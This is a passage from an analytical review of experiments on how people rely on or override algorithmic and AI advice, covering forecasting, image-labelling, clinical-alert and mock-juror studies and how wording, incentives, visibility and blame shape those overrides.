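They also chose before seeing the facts about the state they would have to rank and before making an estimate, so they can't have been attached to their own forecast. Overconfidence is one explanation, and another is that people like their pay to depend on themselves.

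Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that much of the apparent aversion to algorithms in earlier experiments was reluctance to give up one's own work. They therefore removed the participant's own forecast from the experiment. They asked 138 people, mostly with business experience, to play a division's head of finance and report a forecast of sales growth to top management. A management accountant had predicted 4.2%. A second forecast of 5.9% came from either another accountant or an AI, with a past record either equal to the first accountant's or better.

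| Source of the 5.9% forecast | Average report, equal record | Average report, better record |
|---|---|---|
| Another accountant | 4.70% | 4.88% |
| AI | 4.66% | 4.71% |

The AI's forecast influenced people almost as much as the accountant's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Kotzian and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion largely disappears when people don't have to abandon a forecast of their own.

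That goes further than the experiment allows. No group in it had a forecast of its own, so the effect of ownership is inferred by comparing these results with results from other studies. The groups were also small, at around 35 people each. Participants responded weakly to evidence about either source, which makes a bias against algorithms hard to detect. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have moved close to 5.9% when the second source had the better record, but on average people stayed below 5% even when that source was human.

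Kotzian and colleagues describe the standard experiment as one in which people make a forecast and then decide whether to swap it for the algorithm's. This doesn't fit Dietvorst's experiments very well, because his participants chose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's before making any that counted, although some had made practice forecasts.

The paper attributes the remaining aversion to inattention. Participants gave a second accountant some credit for a better record, but gave an AI with the same record less. This evidence is also weak, because the effect for the accountant was significant only at the 10% level and the gap between accountant and AI could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 204 people and a wider gap in past accuracy, a better perceived record again mattered for human forecasters. Participants who thought top management distrusted the AI did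 not use its forecast any less, which is relevant to the question of visible reliance.

Logg's experiment is the better evidence of the two, and it suggests that people reject algorithms more because they trust themselves than because they are attached to work they have finished. If so, telling people to "use your judgment" appeals to that trust and would probably lead to more overrides, including by people with no private information to justify them.

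Professionals may be especially open to this appeal. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source than the public did. When the advice came from an algorithm, they ignored most of it, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's as a result. The comparison used only three forecasts, which is too few to conclude that national security professionals generally forecast worse than the public.

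### Changing the description of the adviser

Experimenters have varied how they describe the algorithm far more often than how they describe the override. In the simplest of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were given an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were accurate and referred to the same calculation. People who read that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for the others.

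The label had a similar effect when people predicted the chart positions of songs and when they guessed how attractive a stranger would find someone. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attractiveness task, and on average the researchers predicted the opposite.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, some received the estimate of one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The first group moved their own estimates 24% of the way toward the advice, and the second group moved theirs 34%. Logg and colleagues argue that someone who has the average of 314 guesses should more or less drop their own.

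The effect of a label also depends on the task and on which human the algorithm is compared with. The same paper describes work by Dijkstra and colleagues in which participants agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. Promberger and Baron found that people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

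Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, tested the effect of describing advice as a combination of AI and human expertise. Almost 1,500 participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third received no advice, another third received advice from an AI trained on thousands of local listings, and the rest received advice from what the researchers called "human-centered AI", which they said also drew on five people who knew the city's property market. The two kinds of advice were about equally accurate.

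Mentioning human expertise made people rely more on the advice, especially if their pay was fixed. On the first apartment, participants with fixed pay moved about 9 percentage points further towards the advice when they thought experts had contributed. Over the last five apartments, the difference was about 5 points. For people paid by their accuracy, mentioning expertise made practically no difference on the first apartment.

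In a follow-up survey, Greiner's team asked 1,516 people how credible they would find such an AI, and varied the description of how it combined human and machine predictions. Some read that the experts made the final prediction after seeing the algorithm's. Others read that the algorithm made the final prediction. Average credibility was 6.1 out of 10 in both groups, and no other description was rated significantly higher or lower. The wording may have had no effect because many people didn't take it in. When asked afterwards, only half of the first group and about a third of the second could pick out the description they had read.

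All these descriptions give people information about where the advice came from. Someone who learns that local experts contributed to a price may reasonably expect it to be more accurate. A label can therefore change *p*, the estimated risk, without changing the deviation penalty.

### Pay and the quality of the advice

Greiner and colleagues also varied how participants earned money. Some received a fixed sum, some were paid for accuracy, and some competed in a tournament. Both kinds of incentive made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. By the last five apartments, people paid for accuracy moved about 9 percentage points further towards the AI's advice than those with fixed pay, and people in tournaments about 7. Their final errors did not clearly fall, perhaps because first guesses varied so much.

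*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of the project by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, contrasts this with experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which incentives seemed to make people rely less on algorithms. Participants appeared to put their extra effort into working out their own answers.

The quality of the advice is at most part of the explanation. The advice in Vienna was excellent, so participants who wanted to earn more had good reason to follow it. In a statistical analysis that predicted the true price from the advice and the participant's first guess, the advice had a weight of about 0.85 and the guess about 0.05. But the algorithms in the older experiments were apparently worth following too.

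Incentives can also make people overestimate their own ability. In one of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 206 participants different pay rules. People who earned $1 for getting within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than people who faced stricter rules, even though the model was still the better choice. Their confidence in the model was about the same, but their confidence in themselves averaged 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the others.

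McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests another reason for the mixed results. For the earlier judge with costs of 1 and 3, a penalty of 1 lowers the cut-off for release from 0.25 to 0.20 when the algorithm recommends detention. If the court doubles both costs and leaves the penalty alone, the cut-off rises to 2/9, or about 0.22. If it multiplies both costs by ten instead, the cut-off is about 0.24. Pay for accuracy likewise weakens the influence of other motives, so it should reduce overrides by people who ignore good advice out of self-regard and increase overrides by people who follow advice out of fear. The Viennese participants with fixed pay were probably in the first group, since the advice was much better than their guesses and they still followed it only partway.

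In a courtroom, by contrast, blame is likely to grow with the harm at stake. If a released defendant might commit a murder instead of missing a hearing, the judge's deviation penalty presumably rises too. If all the losses and the penalty rise in the same proportion, the cut-off stays at 0.20. An experiment that raises the stakes could therefore increase or decrease overrides, depending on whether it adds more to the reward for being right or to the blame for being wrong.

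### An experiment on the words themselves

None of these experiments changed only the description of an override. Dietvorst and colleagues came close unintentionally. Participants who could move each forecast a little read about "adjusting" the model, while those who could replace ten forecasts read about "overruling" it. The harsher word doesn't seem to have deterred anyone. In the first experiment, 76% of the people offered adjustment and 73% of those offered overruling chose the model, and those who could overrule ten forecasts changed 8.5 of them on average. In the second, 75% and 77% chose the model, respectively. But the two groups also differed in how they could change the forecasts, and the stakes were low because the forecasts were about strangers' maths tests.

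A proper test would give everyone the same power over the same cases. Suppose participants play a magistrate and lose 1 point for each needless detention and 3 for each bad release, with points worth real money. The best cut-off is then 25%. The algorithm puts each defendant's risk at 40% because of a missed court date, and recommends detention. Participants also see a fact that the algorithm lacked, and how often similar defendants with that fact caused trouble:

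| What the participant learns | Risk given that fact | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jail records confirm that he was in custody all day | 15% | release |
| Jail records show that he was in custody until noon | 22% | release, narrowly |
| He says that he was in custody, but no record confirms it | 30% | detain |

The three groups would differ only in the label on the release button. One would see "Use your judgment: release", another "Go against the data: release", and the third just "Release". All three would read the same account of what the algorithm knew and how accurate it was, then answer questions to show they understood it. They would also state each defendant's risk before deciding. If two groups state the same risk but one releases fewer people, the wording has affected something other than their beliefs about the risk. If the stated risks differ, the wording has probably changed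 what people think the algorithm already took into account.

The 22% case is the most informative because a modest penalty for deviating is enough to change the decision there. If the phrase "against the data" reduced releases at 15% and 22%, it would be suppressing good overrides, whereas a drop only at 30% would mean it was preventing bad ones. The experiment should also include cases where the algorithm recommends release. In those cases, the phrase should reduce detentions if it makes people follow the algorithm, but not if it only makes them nervous about releasing anyone.

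To study attribution, the experimenters could separately randomise whether the case record shows the participant's name or only "the court". If names matter because they make failed overrides easier to trace, the gap between the "judgment" and "against the data" wordings might widen when the name is shown. But it might shrink if a name makes people think harder about each case and pay less attention to the button's wording.

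Two problems would remain. Participants may take "go against the data" as a hint that the researchers disapprove of overriding, so the researchers should ask them afterwards what they thought the study was for. Participants may also infer from the phrase that few people override, and norm theory implies that this would make them anticipate more regret. Asking them to guess how often others had released each defendant would help to detect this inference.

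The sample would have to be large. If each participant made one decision and the wording lowered the release rate from 30% to 20%, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 per group. Most of the experiments above had far fewer people per group, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size even if they had tested for it.

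## Experiments on discomfort, responsibility and being watched

The label on a release button is more likely to matter if people already feel uneasy about going against an algorithm. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) measured that unease. In four studies, 1,445 online crd-workers classified images with recommendations from an AI, some of which were wrong. People could classify the images perfectly on their own, but a substantial share of workers followed the wrong recommendations.

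*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier report on the project, covers three studies with 1,085 workers. The workers followed wrong advice on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and did so more often when it came from an algorithm than when identical advice came from humans. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020) describes the project's first experiments, in which wrong advice from an AI was persuasive even compared with advice credited to a crowd.

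### Discomfort at disagreeing

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people go along with others: they think the others are probably right (informational conformity), or they want to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, participants conformed on 37% of trials when everyone around them gave the same obviously wrong answer, as Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recount in *More Isn't Always Better*.

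Researchers usually explain overreliance on AI by saying that people treat its advice as evidence about the right answer, or follow it to save attention. Liel and Zalmanson also propose a normative explanation, that workers feel uncomfortable contradicting algorithms because algorithms have a legitimate place in the workplace. They measured this discomfort and found that it statistically accounted for part of the tendency to follow wrong advice.

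This experiment comes closer than any other here to measuring how it feels to go against the machine. But mediation is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the researchers measured the discomfort and didn't vary it. A worker may also feel uncomfortable about disagreeing because they suspect the AI has spotted something in the image, in which case their motive for deferring is informational. Someone who has already given in to bad advice may report discomfort to explain why they followed it.

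Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large real-life impact. That fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model if the higher stakes left the penalty for deviating unchanged, which is less likely for judges and doctors.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to advice from several AIs. Across two studies, 348 people predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending or speed-dating choices, first alone and then after seeing the AIs' predictions. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People relied on the AIs too much when most of them agreed, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement left people confused. A dissenter may make it easier to reject the majority's advice because the person is no longer alone in disagreeing. But dissent is also evidence that the majority is wrong, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of discomfort either.

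### Being seen to follow the AI

Other experiments have found the opposite pressure, the image concern that *k* represents in the earlier extension of the model. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 Americans to identify 50 blurred images. They assigned each image to one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the recommendation differed from their answer, they could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and they earned a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly drawn image was correct.

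Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review had no effect on their pay, and the caller was a stranger.

Expecting the review lowered AI use by 4.5 percentage points, from 44% of all rounds, and final accuracy by 2.7 points, from 80.9%. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who expected no review switched 79% of the time, and those who expected one switched 6.9 points less often. Almog estimates that participants passed up recommendations that were 85% accurate and kept answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. Their own answers were probably right even less often, because the estimate uses 85% for the AI's accuracy, and an AI is less likely to be right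 about an image when a person disagrees with it.

Of the 110 people expecting a review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who expected none. Among those expecting a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group. Some of those expecting a review apparently knew that they were using the AI less than they could. The whole effect of the review came from participants who were not White. That analysis was exploratory, and the pattern did not recur in Almog's larger experiment in a real labour market.

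#### The Upwork experiment

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, to do a similar image job for $10. The workers knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, and that scores from a human resources (HR) specialist would guide the choice. A third of them knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Almog told all of them that the specialist had been asked to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task.

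| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers with visible reliance spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but their first answers were not significantly more accurate. They also didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to reject, and their extra overrides were about as good as random ones. To check this, Almog took the results of workers whose reliance was private and cancelled 14% of their switches at random. The average gain from having the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers with visible reliance gained.

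Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also read that the specialist had received assurances about their own strong track record. They relied on the AI just as little as the other half, although Almog had expected the assurances to ease their worries. Many said the assurances raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

#### What the workers feared

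Almog then tested what workers thought their reliance on the AI would signal. After the task, he offered to leave feedback on their public profiles, where future employers could read it, and let each worker choose one sentence to include, praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The choice could affect their careers, so they had a reason to make it carefully. Workers whose reliance was visible learned that the feedback would also state whether they had used the AI more or less than average. If they worried about how that would look, they could pick the sentence that best countered that impression.

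Among workers whose reliance was private, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% of the rest. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, at 57.3% and 48.7% respectively. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated how important it was to signal each trait. Confidence in judgment ranked last for work in general but first for work involving AI.

The feedback exercise may have exaggerated the shift in workers' choices, because its instructions reminded those with visible reliance that heavy use of AI might concern future employers and that the sentence they chose could help. The exercise came after the image task, so these instructions can't explain why those workers had relied less on the AI. There is decent evidence that they associate relying on AI with lacking confidence, but weaker evidence that this worry caused the drop in reliance. If it did, they kept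 their own answers partly to show that they could exercise judgment.

The workers also gave each other lower scores for using AI. Almog asked 93 of those he rehired to score the profiles of 20 others. Their bonus depended on how accurate their eventual partner would be in the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Some of this penalty could be reasonable, because if two people had the same final accuracy, the one who switched less often probably made better first guesses.

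Almog's model shows how such scoring can distort decisions. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. Someone who expects to lose 0.36 points for each point of reliance should switch only when they are less than 49% sure (85 minus 36), so accuracy falls because they keep some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's. Accuracy would also fall if evaluators rewarded reliance, because the threshold would rise above 85% and workers would give up some answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's.

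### Sharing the blame

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2024) tested whether managers would follow bad advice to avoid having to explain themselves. They asked 143 working managers in German-speaking countries to play the head of a business unit making walking aids and forecast next year's sales. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, recommended a figure, which the managers could adjust. The recommendation was poor because the researchers had produced it with a method that suits steady sales but not growing ones.

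If the final forecast missed by more than 10%, the imaginary management board would question the manager's competence and expect a written justification of at least 200 characters. In some groups, however, managers who left the recommendation unchanged would not have to justify anything, however large the miss. The researchers call the adviser in these groups "blamable". The managers' average adjustments were as follows:

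| Adviser | Any large miss needs a justification | No justification if the advice is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers adjusted a human adviser's forecast about half as much when following it excused them from blame, and their average error rose from 16.98% to 18.40%. When the adviser was an AI, the same excuse made almost no difference to their errors. Aschauer and colleagues think managers prefer a human scapegoat because their superiors will more readily accept that a person was at fault. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI treated it more like the human adviser. When they could blame it, they adjusted its forecast by 4.48% on average, compared with 6.85% among less comfortable managers.

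These results are suggestive at best. The difference between the human and the AI just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and the rise in error was weaker still. The smallest group had only 23 people. Of the original 225 managers, 82 were excluded based on comprehension questions, leaving 87 in the groups without the excuse and 56 in the groups with it, so the remaining managers may not have been comparable. Managers also reported feeling less responsible when they could blame either kind of adviser, which fits poorly with the idea that only a human could take the blame.

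Liel and Zalmanson's crowd-workers deferred more to an algorithm than to people, while these managers, if the result holds up, deferred more to a person. The managers needed an adviser whose failure would excuse their own, which gave them an extra reason to care who advised them.

#### Regret and what everyone else does

Norm theory predicts more regret when a bad outcome follows an unusual choice. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested this with a story about a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee notices whether others usually consult a senior analyst or an AI tool, and then uses one of them to prepare a report, which the client dislikes. The 245 participants in the analysis imagined being the employee and rated their regret from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were:

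| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Employee used the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

In the researchers' main analysis, going against the norm added 0.25 points of regret and using the AI added 0.89. The averages above suggest that going against the norm increased regret only among people who had used the AI. Those who had asked the analyst felt about the same regret whether or not this was usual at the firm. Whether the employee had learned the norm from a superior or from colleagues made no significant difference.

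Participants' written answers offer a possible reason. When asked to explain their regret, people who had consulted the analyst in a firm where others used AI often blamed the analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that shifting blame may reduce regret, and that technology is harder to blame. If so, a magistrate who asks an experienced colleague before overriding a risk tool might expect less regret than one who decides alone, even in a court where overrides are rare.

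That goes well beyond what the experiment tested. The employee chose between two sources of help and never saw a recommendation to override. The story also fixed the employee's choice, so the ratings measure the regret people imagined after a failure, not whether expecting regret would have changed what they did.

#### When there is only one option left

Following a machine might also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. One group could choose any of them, while for the other groups an AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to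 a crash.

Afterwards, people with only one selectable action said they felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt as responsible as those with six, even though the AI had ruled out four of the six. People with a single option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it, but they didn't hold the AI's developer any more responsible than the other groups did.

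Restricting the options did not improve decisions unless it left only one. Faas and colleagues conclude that getting the best performance from a safety system may conflict with keeping a human who feels responsible for it.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether people feel guiltier after overriding an AI than after following it, because it didn't compare the two. Participants could go against the AI only by rejecting every action. They did this in less than 2% of decisions, and it could not save the drone. Being allowed to refuse may matter little to someone who has no useful alternative. Immigration officers could be in a similar position if they are free to depart from the detention tool but expect a supervisor to reverse their decisions.

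### Having to write down a reason

In the forecasting experiment, managers could avoid writing a justification by following the advice. Some medical software works the same way. The trial protocol *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't help. The alert summarized the guideline and included a box for typing a reason to prescribe anyway. The reason would appear in the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

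Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the results of this trial in 2016. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The alert therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the fall. It enforced a fixed guideline, so the trial did not test whether clinicians would defer to an algorithm's prediction about a particular patient.

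A related pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), used the same kind of alert but turned it off for patients whose records listed a condition, such as heart failure, that exempted them from the guideline. Clinicians therefore did not have to justify the good overrides that were easiest to predict.

#### Why following becomes easier

Suppose a doctor sees 20 alerts a day and has to write a reason for each override, which takes a minute. Overriding half of the alerts means ten minutes of writing that the doctor would avoid by following them all. A busy doctor who is undecided about an alert can save time by agreeing with it, even without finding it convincing. The minute per override is the flat cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

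Putting the reason in the patient's record probably adds a penalty for deviating from the guideline. If the antibiotic causes a bad reaction, anyone reviewing the case will see that the doctor documented going against the guideline, whereas a doctor who follows it and misses a bacterial infection leaves no such record.

The trial tested the writing and the visibility together, so it can't separate their effects. Researchers could do so by having two groups write the same amount, one in a private box and the other in a visible one. A hospital could also remove the imbalance by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. If each reason took a minute to write, a doctor making 20 decisions a day would spend an average of two minutes a day on them.

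Having to give a reason may also improve overrides. A checkable fact takes only a few words to record ("jail confirms he was in custody"), while a hunch is hard to put into writing, so in principle the requirement should discourage hunches more than it discourages broken-leg cases. That works only if people write real reasons, and in many systems they don't. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) examined about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, for another 43.3%. They typed their own text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

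#### Later trials

Newer alerts have made it even easier to follow the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert for patients with both kidney disease and high blood pressure. Clinicians who accepted its advice got ready-made orders to sign. To override it, they had to pick a reason from a list, such as "will discuss with patient", or choose "other". They could also defer the alert until the next visit. Picking a reason takes less effort than writing one, but it gives a reviewer less to assess, since "will review chart" would suit almost any case.

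Another later trial, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for UTI* (2024), used prompts based on a patient's estimated risk of drug-resistant bacteria. The prompts recommended standard antibiotics for hospital patients with urinary infections when that risk was low. The researchers tested the prompts together with education and feedback, so the trial can't isolate what a demand for reasons would add.

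The most relevant trial has a published protocol but no results yet. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) uses a machine-learning model to identify patients at elevated risk of overdose. For these patients, an alert prompts clinicians to justify starting a new opioid prescription, ordering a high dose or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Clinicians often know things about a patient's pain or circumstances that are missing from a model's data, so the trial could show whether such alerts also discourage good overrides, but only if it measures untreated pain as well as overdoses.

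### What others could see

Almog's workers moved away from the AI when someone was watching, while clinicians moved towards the guideline. The observers in these studies saw different things:

| Study | What the observer could see | Observer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almog, video call | How often the person switched to the AI's answer | A researcher they would meet once | Less reliance on the AI |
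| Almog, Upwork | The same, along with final accuracy | A specialist whose scores affected rehiring | Less reliance on the AI |
| Aschauer and colleagues | A justification for a large miss, with an exemption for unchanged advice | An imaginary management board | Smaller changes to a human's advice, but not to an AI's |
| Meeker and colleagues | A reason for departing from the guideline, or a note that there was none | Other clinicians using the record | Fewer departures |

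Almog's observers saw how often people had followed the AI. The specialist on Upwork also saw overall accuracy, but could not trace a particular mistake to a rejected recommendation. Workers therefore had little reason to fear blame for a specific failed override, and good reason to worry about looking dependent on the AI. The antibiotic alert, by contrast, recorded each departure from the guideline and did not flag clinicians who always followed it.

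A court could use the same data to create either kind of pressure. If it published how often each magistrate agreed with the risk tool, magistrates might override it more often to avoid seeming to follow it automatically. If it published the name of every magistrate who overrode the tool to release someone who was later rearrested, they would probably override it less. Publishing successful overrides alongside failures would give magistrates some credit for using private information well.

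Wording could matter here too. Almog described reliance as how often workers changed their answer, which can sound like giving in. If he had instead reported how often they rejected advice from a system with 85% accuracy, the same behaviour might have looked stubborn. He didn't compare the two descriptions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The order of events also affects what an observer can notice. Almog's participants committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation, so an observer could see every switch. Almog points out that when the recommendation comes first, it can take days or months to work out who relies on it heavily. If a magistrate finds the tool's recommendation already in the file, an observer can spot an override at once but can't tell whether agreement reflects deference or an independent view. Being watched is then more likely to push the magistrate towards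 the algorithm.

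## How mock jurors and the public judge someone who overrode

A magistrate's fear of blame for a failed override is realistic only if observers blame overrides more than other mistakes. To test this, researchers describe a professional who had a decision aid, such as a checklist, a score or an AI program, and whose decision ended badly. They then ask mock jurors or members of the public how much the professional was at fault.

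Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor over a failed audit. When the auditor's decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for not using it at all. They held the auditor less responsible for following it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to their judgments.

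People can reasonably think worse of someone who ignores a good source than of someone who ignores a bad one. Comparing an auditor who overrode an aid with one who made the same mistake without an aid is more awkward. The first auditor had received a warning, but if jurors assign more blame for that reason, an auditor who already has a firm opinion has a reason not to consult the aid.

Real judges had reacted similarly a few years earlier. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, asked American trial judges about another alleged audit failure. The judges considered the auditor more liable for using an aid incompletely than for using none. Using it fully did not protect the auditor when the aid had failed to find the error. Incomplete use isn't quite the same as an override, since the auditor may just have skipped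 some steps.

### Defying a score for appendicitis

For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 Americans eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor on trial had to decide whether a patient had appendicitis. In half of the eight versions, he used the Alvarado Score, which turns the patient's symptoms into a number. A score of 7 made appendicitis probable, and a score of 4 did not fit the diagnosis. In the other half, he saw the same symptoms but did not use the score. He then either followed what the symptoms indicated or did the opposite, and the patient suffered the same harm in every version.

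In the conference abstract, jurors who saw the doctor use the score, get a 7 and ignore it were significantly more likely to find that his care fell below the required standard. The journal version, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reports that using the aid had no influence on the verdict, which depended on whether the doctor's decision suited the symptoms. The effect on verdicts reported in the abstract is therefore doubtful.

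In both reports, jurors who found the doctor at fault (249, according to the abstract) wanted a harsher penalty if they had seen him go against the score than if they had seen him follow it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only these jurors rated his punishment, and different versions of the film may have persuaded different kinds of people to find him at fault.

In the second experiment of Pezzo and Pezzo's *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors* (2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision had turned out badly. The doctor had agreed with a decision aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or used no aid. Participants assigned him less fault if he had followed the aid, whether or not he agreed with it, than if he had used none. If he had defied it, they assigned him roughly the same fault as if he had used none.

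The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately. Future doctors therefore seem to have a fair idea of how the public will judge them, at least in a simple written case.

Using a decision aid can also reduce the credit a doctor gets. In Pezzo and Pezzo's first experiment, 59 undergraduates judged a correct diagnosis less favourably, and an incorrect one less harshly, when the doctor had used an aid. The sample is very small, but this is one of the few studies to examine how observers judge good outcomes.

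### Comparing equal treatments

A doctor who overrides an AI usually gives the patient a different treatment from the one it recommended, so observers may be reacting to the treatment rather than the override. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment that can distinguish the two reactions.

Their story concerned a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose, and in all four versions the treatment harmed her. Participants came from a nationally representative sample of American adults. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with these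 average results:

| | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommended the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Doctors who overrode the AI scored 1.22 points lower than doctors who gave the same dose on the AI's recommendation. The scores were 4.55 and 5.77 for the standard dose, and 3.87 and 5.09 for the nonstandard dose. The gaps between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice within the top row (1.90 points) and the bottom row (0.54) differ from this figure because the doctors being compared also gave different doses.

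By the same method, giving the unusual dose lowered a doctor's rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. This effect adds to the effect of overriding. A doctor who overrode the AI to give the unusual dose lost 1.90 points (1.22 + 0.68). A doctor who overrode it to give the standard dose lost 1.22 points for overriding but gained 0.68 for the standard dose, a net loss of 0.54.

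Some legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. These respondents also favoured standard care, but they gave more weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI. They judged a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice to be slightly more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

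Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey for failing comprehension checks. The remaining groups were smaller when the doctor had rejected the advice (311 and 284 people) than when he had accepted it (401 and 360), perhaps because the stories in which he rejected it were harder to follow. The results held when the researchers included everyone who finished.

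#### The replication in the United States and Germany

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Ratings averaged 5.45 when the doctor accepted standard advice, 5.16 when he accepted nonstandard advice, 5.03 when he rejected nonstandard advice and 4.74 when he rejected standard advice.

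They also recruited 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In German malpractice cases, judges usually rely on an independent medical expert appointed by the court, so physicians' opinions matter more there than laypeople's. The table below compares doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support.

| Sample | Standard dose: followed, overrode | Cost of override | Nonstandard dose: followed, overrode | Cost of override |
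|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77, 4.55 | 1.22 | 5.09, 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45, 5.03 | 0.42 | 5.16, 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | 5.24, 4.94 | 0.30 | 4.80, 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians | 6.03, 5.79 | 0.24 | 6.07, 5.31 | 0.76 |

The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The intended figure must be 6.07, because the article's confidence interval for the difference between that average and the 6.03 beside it is centred on about 0.03.

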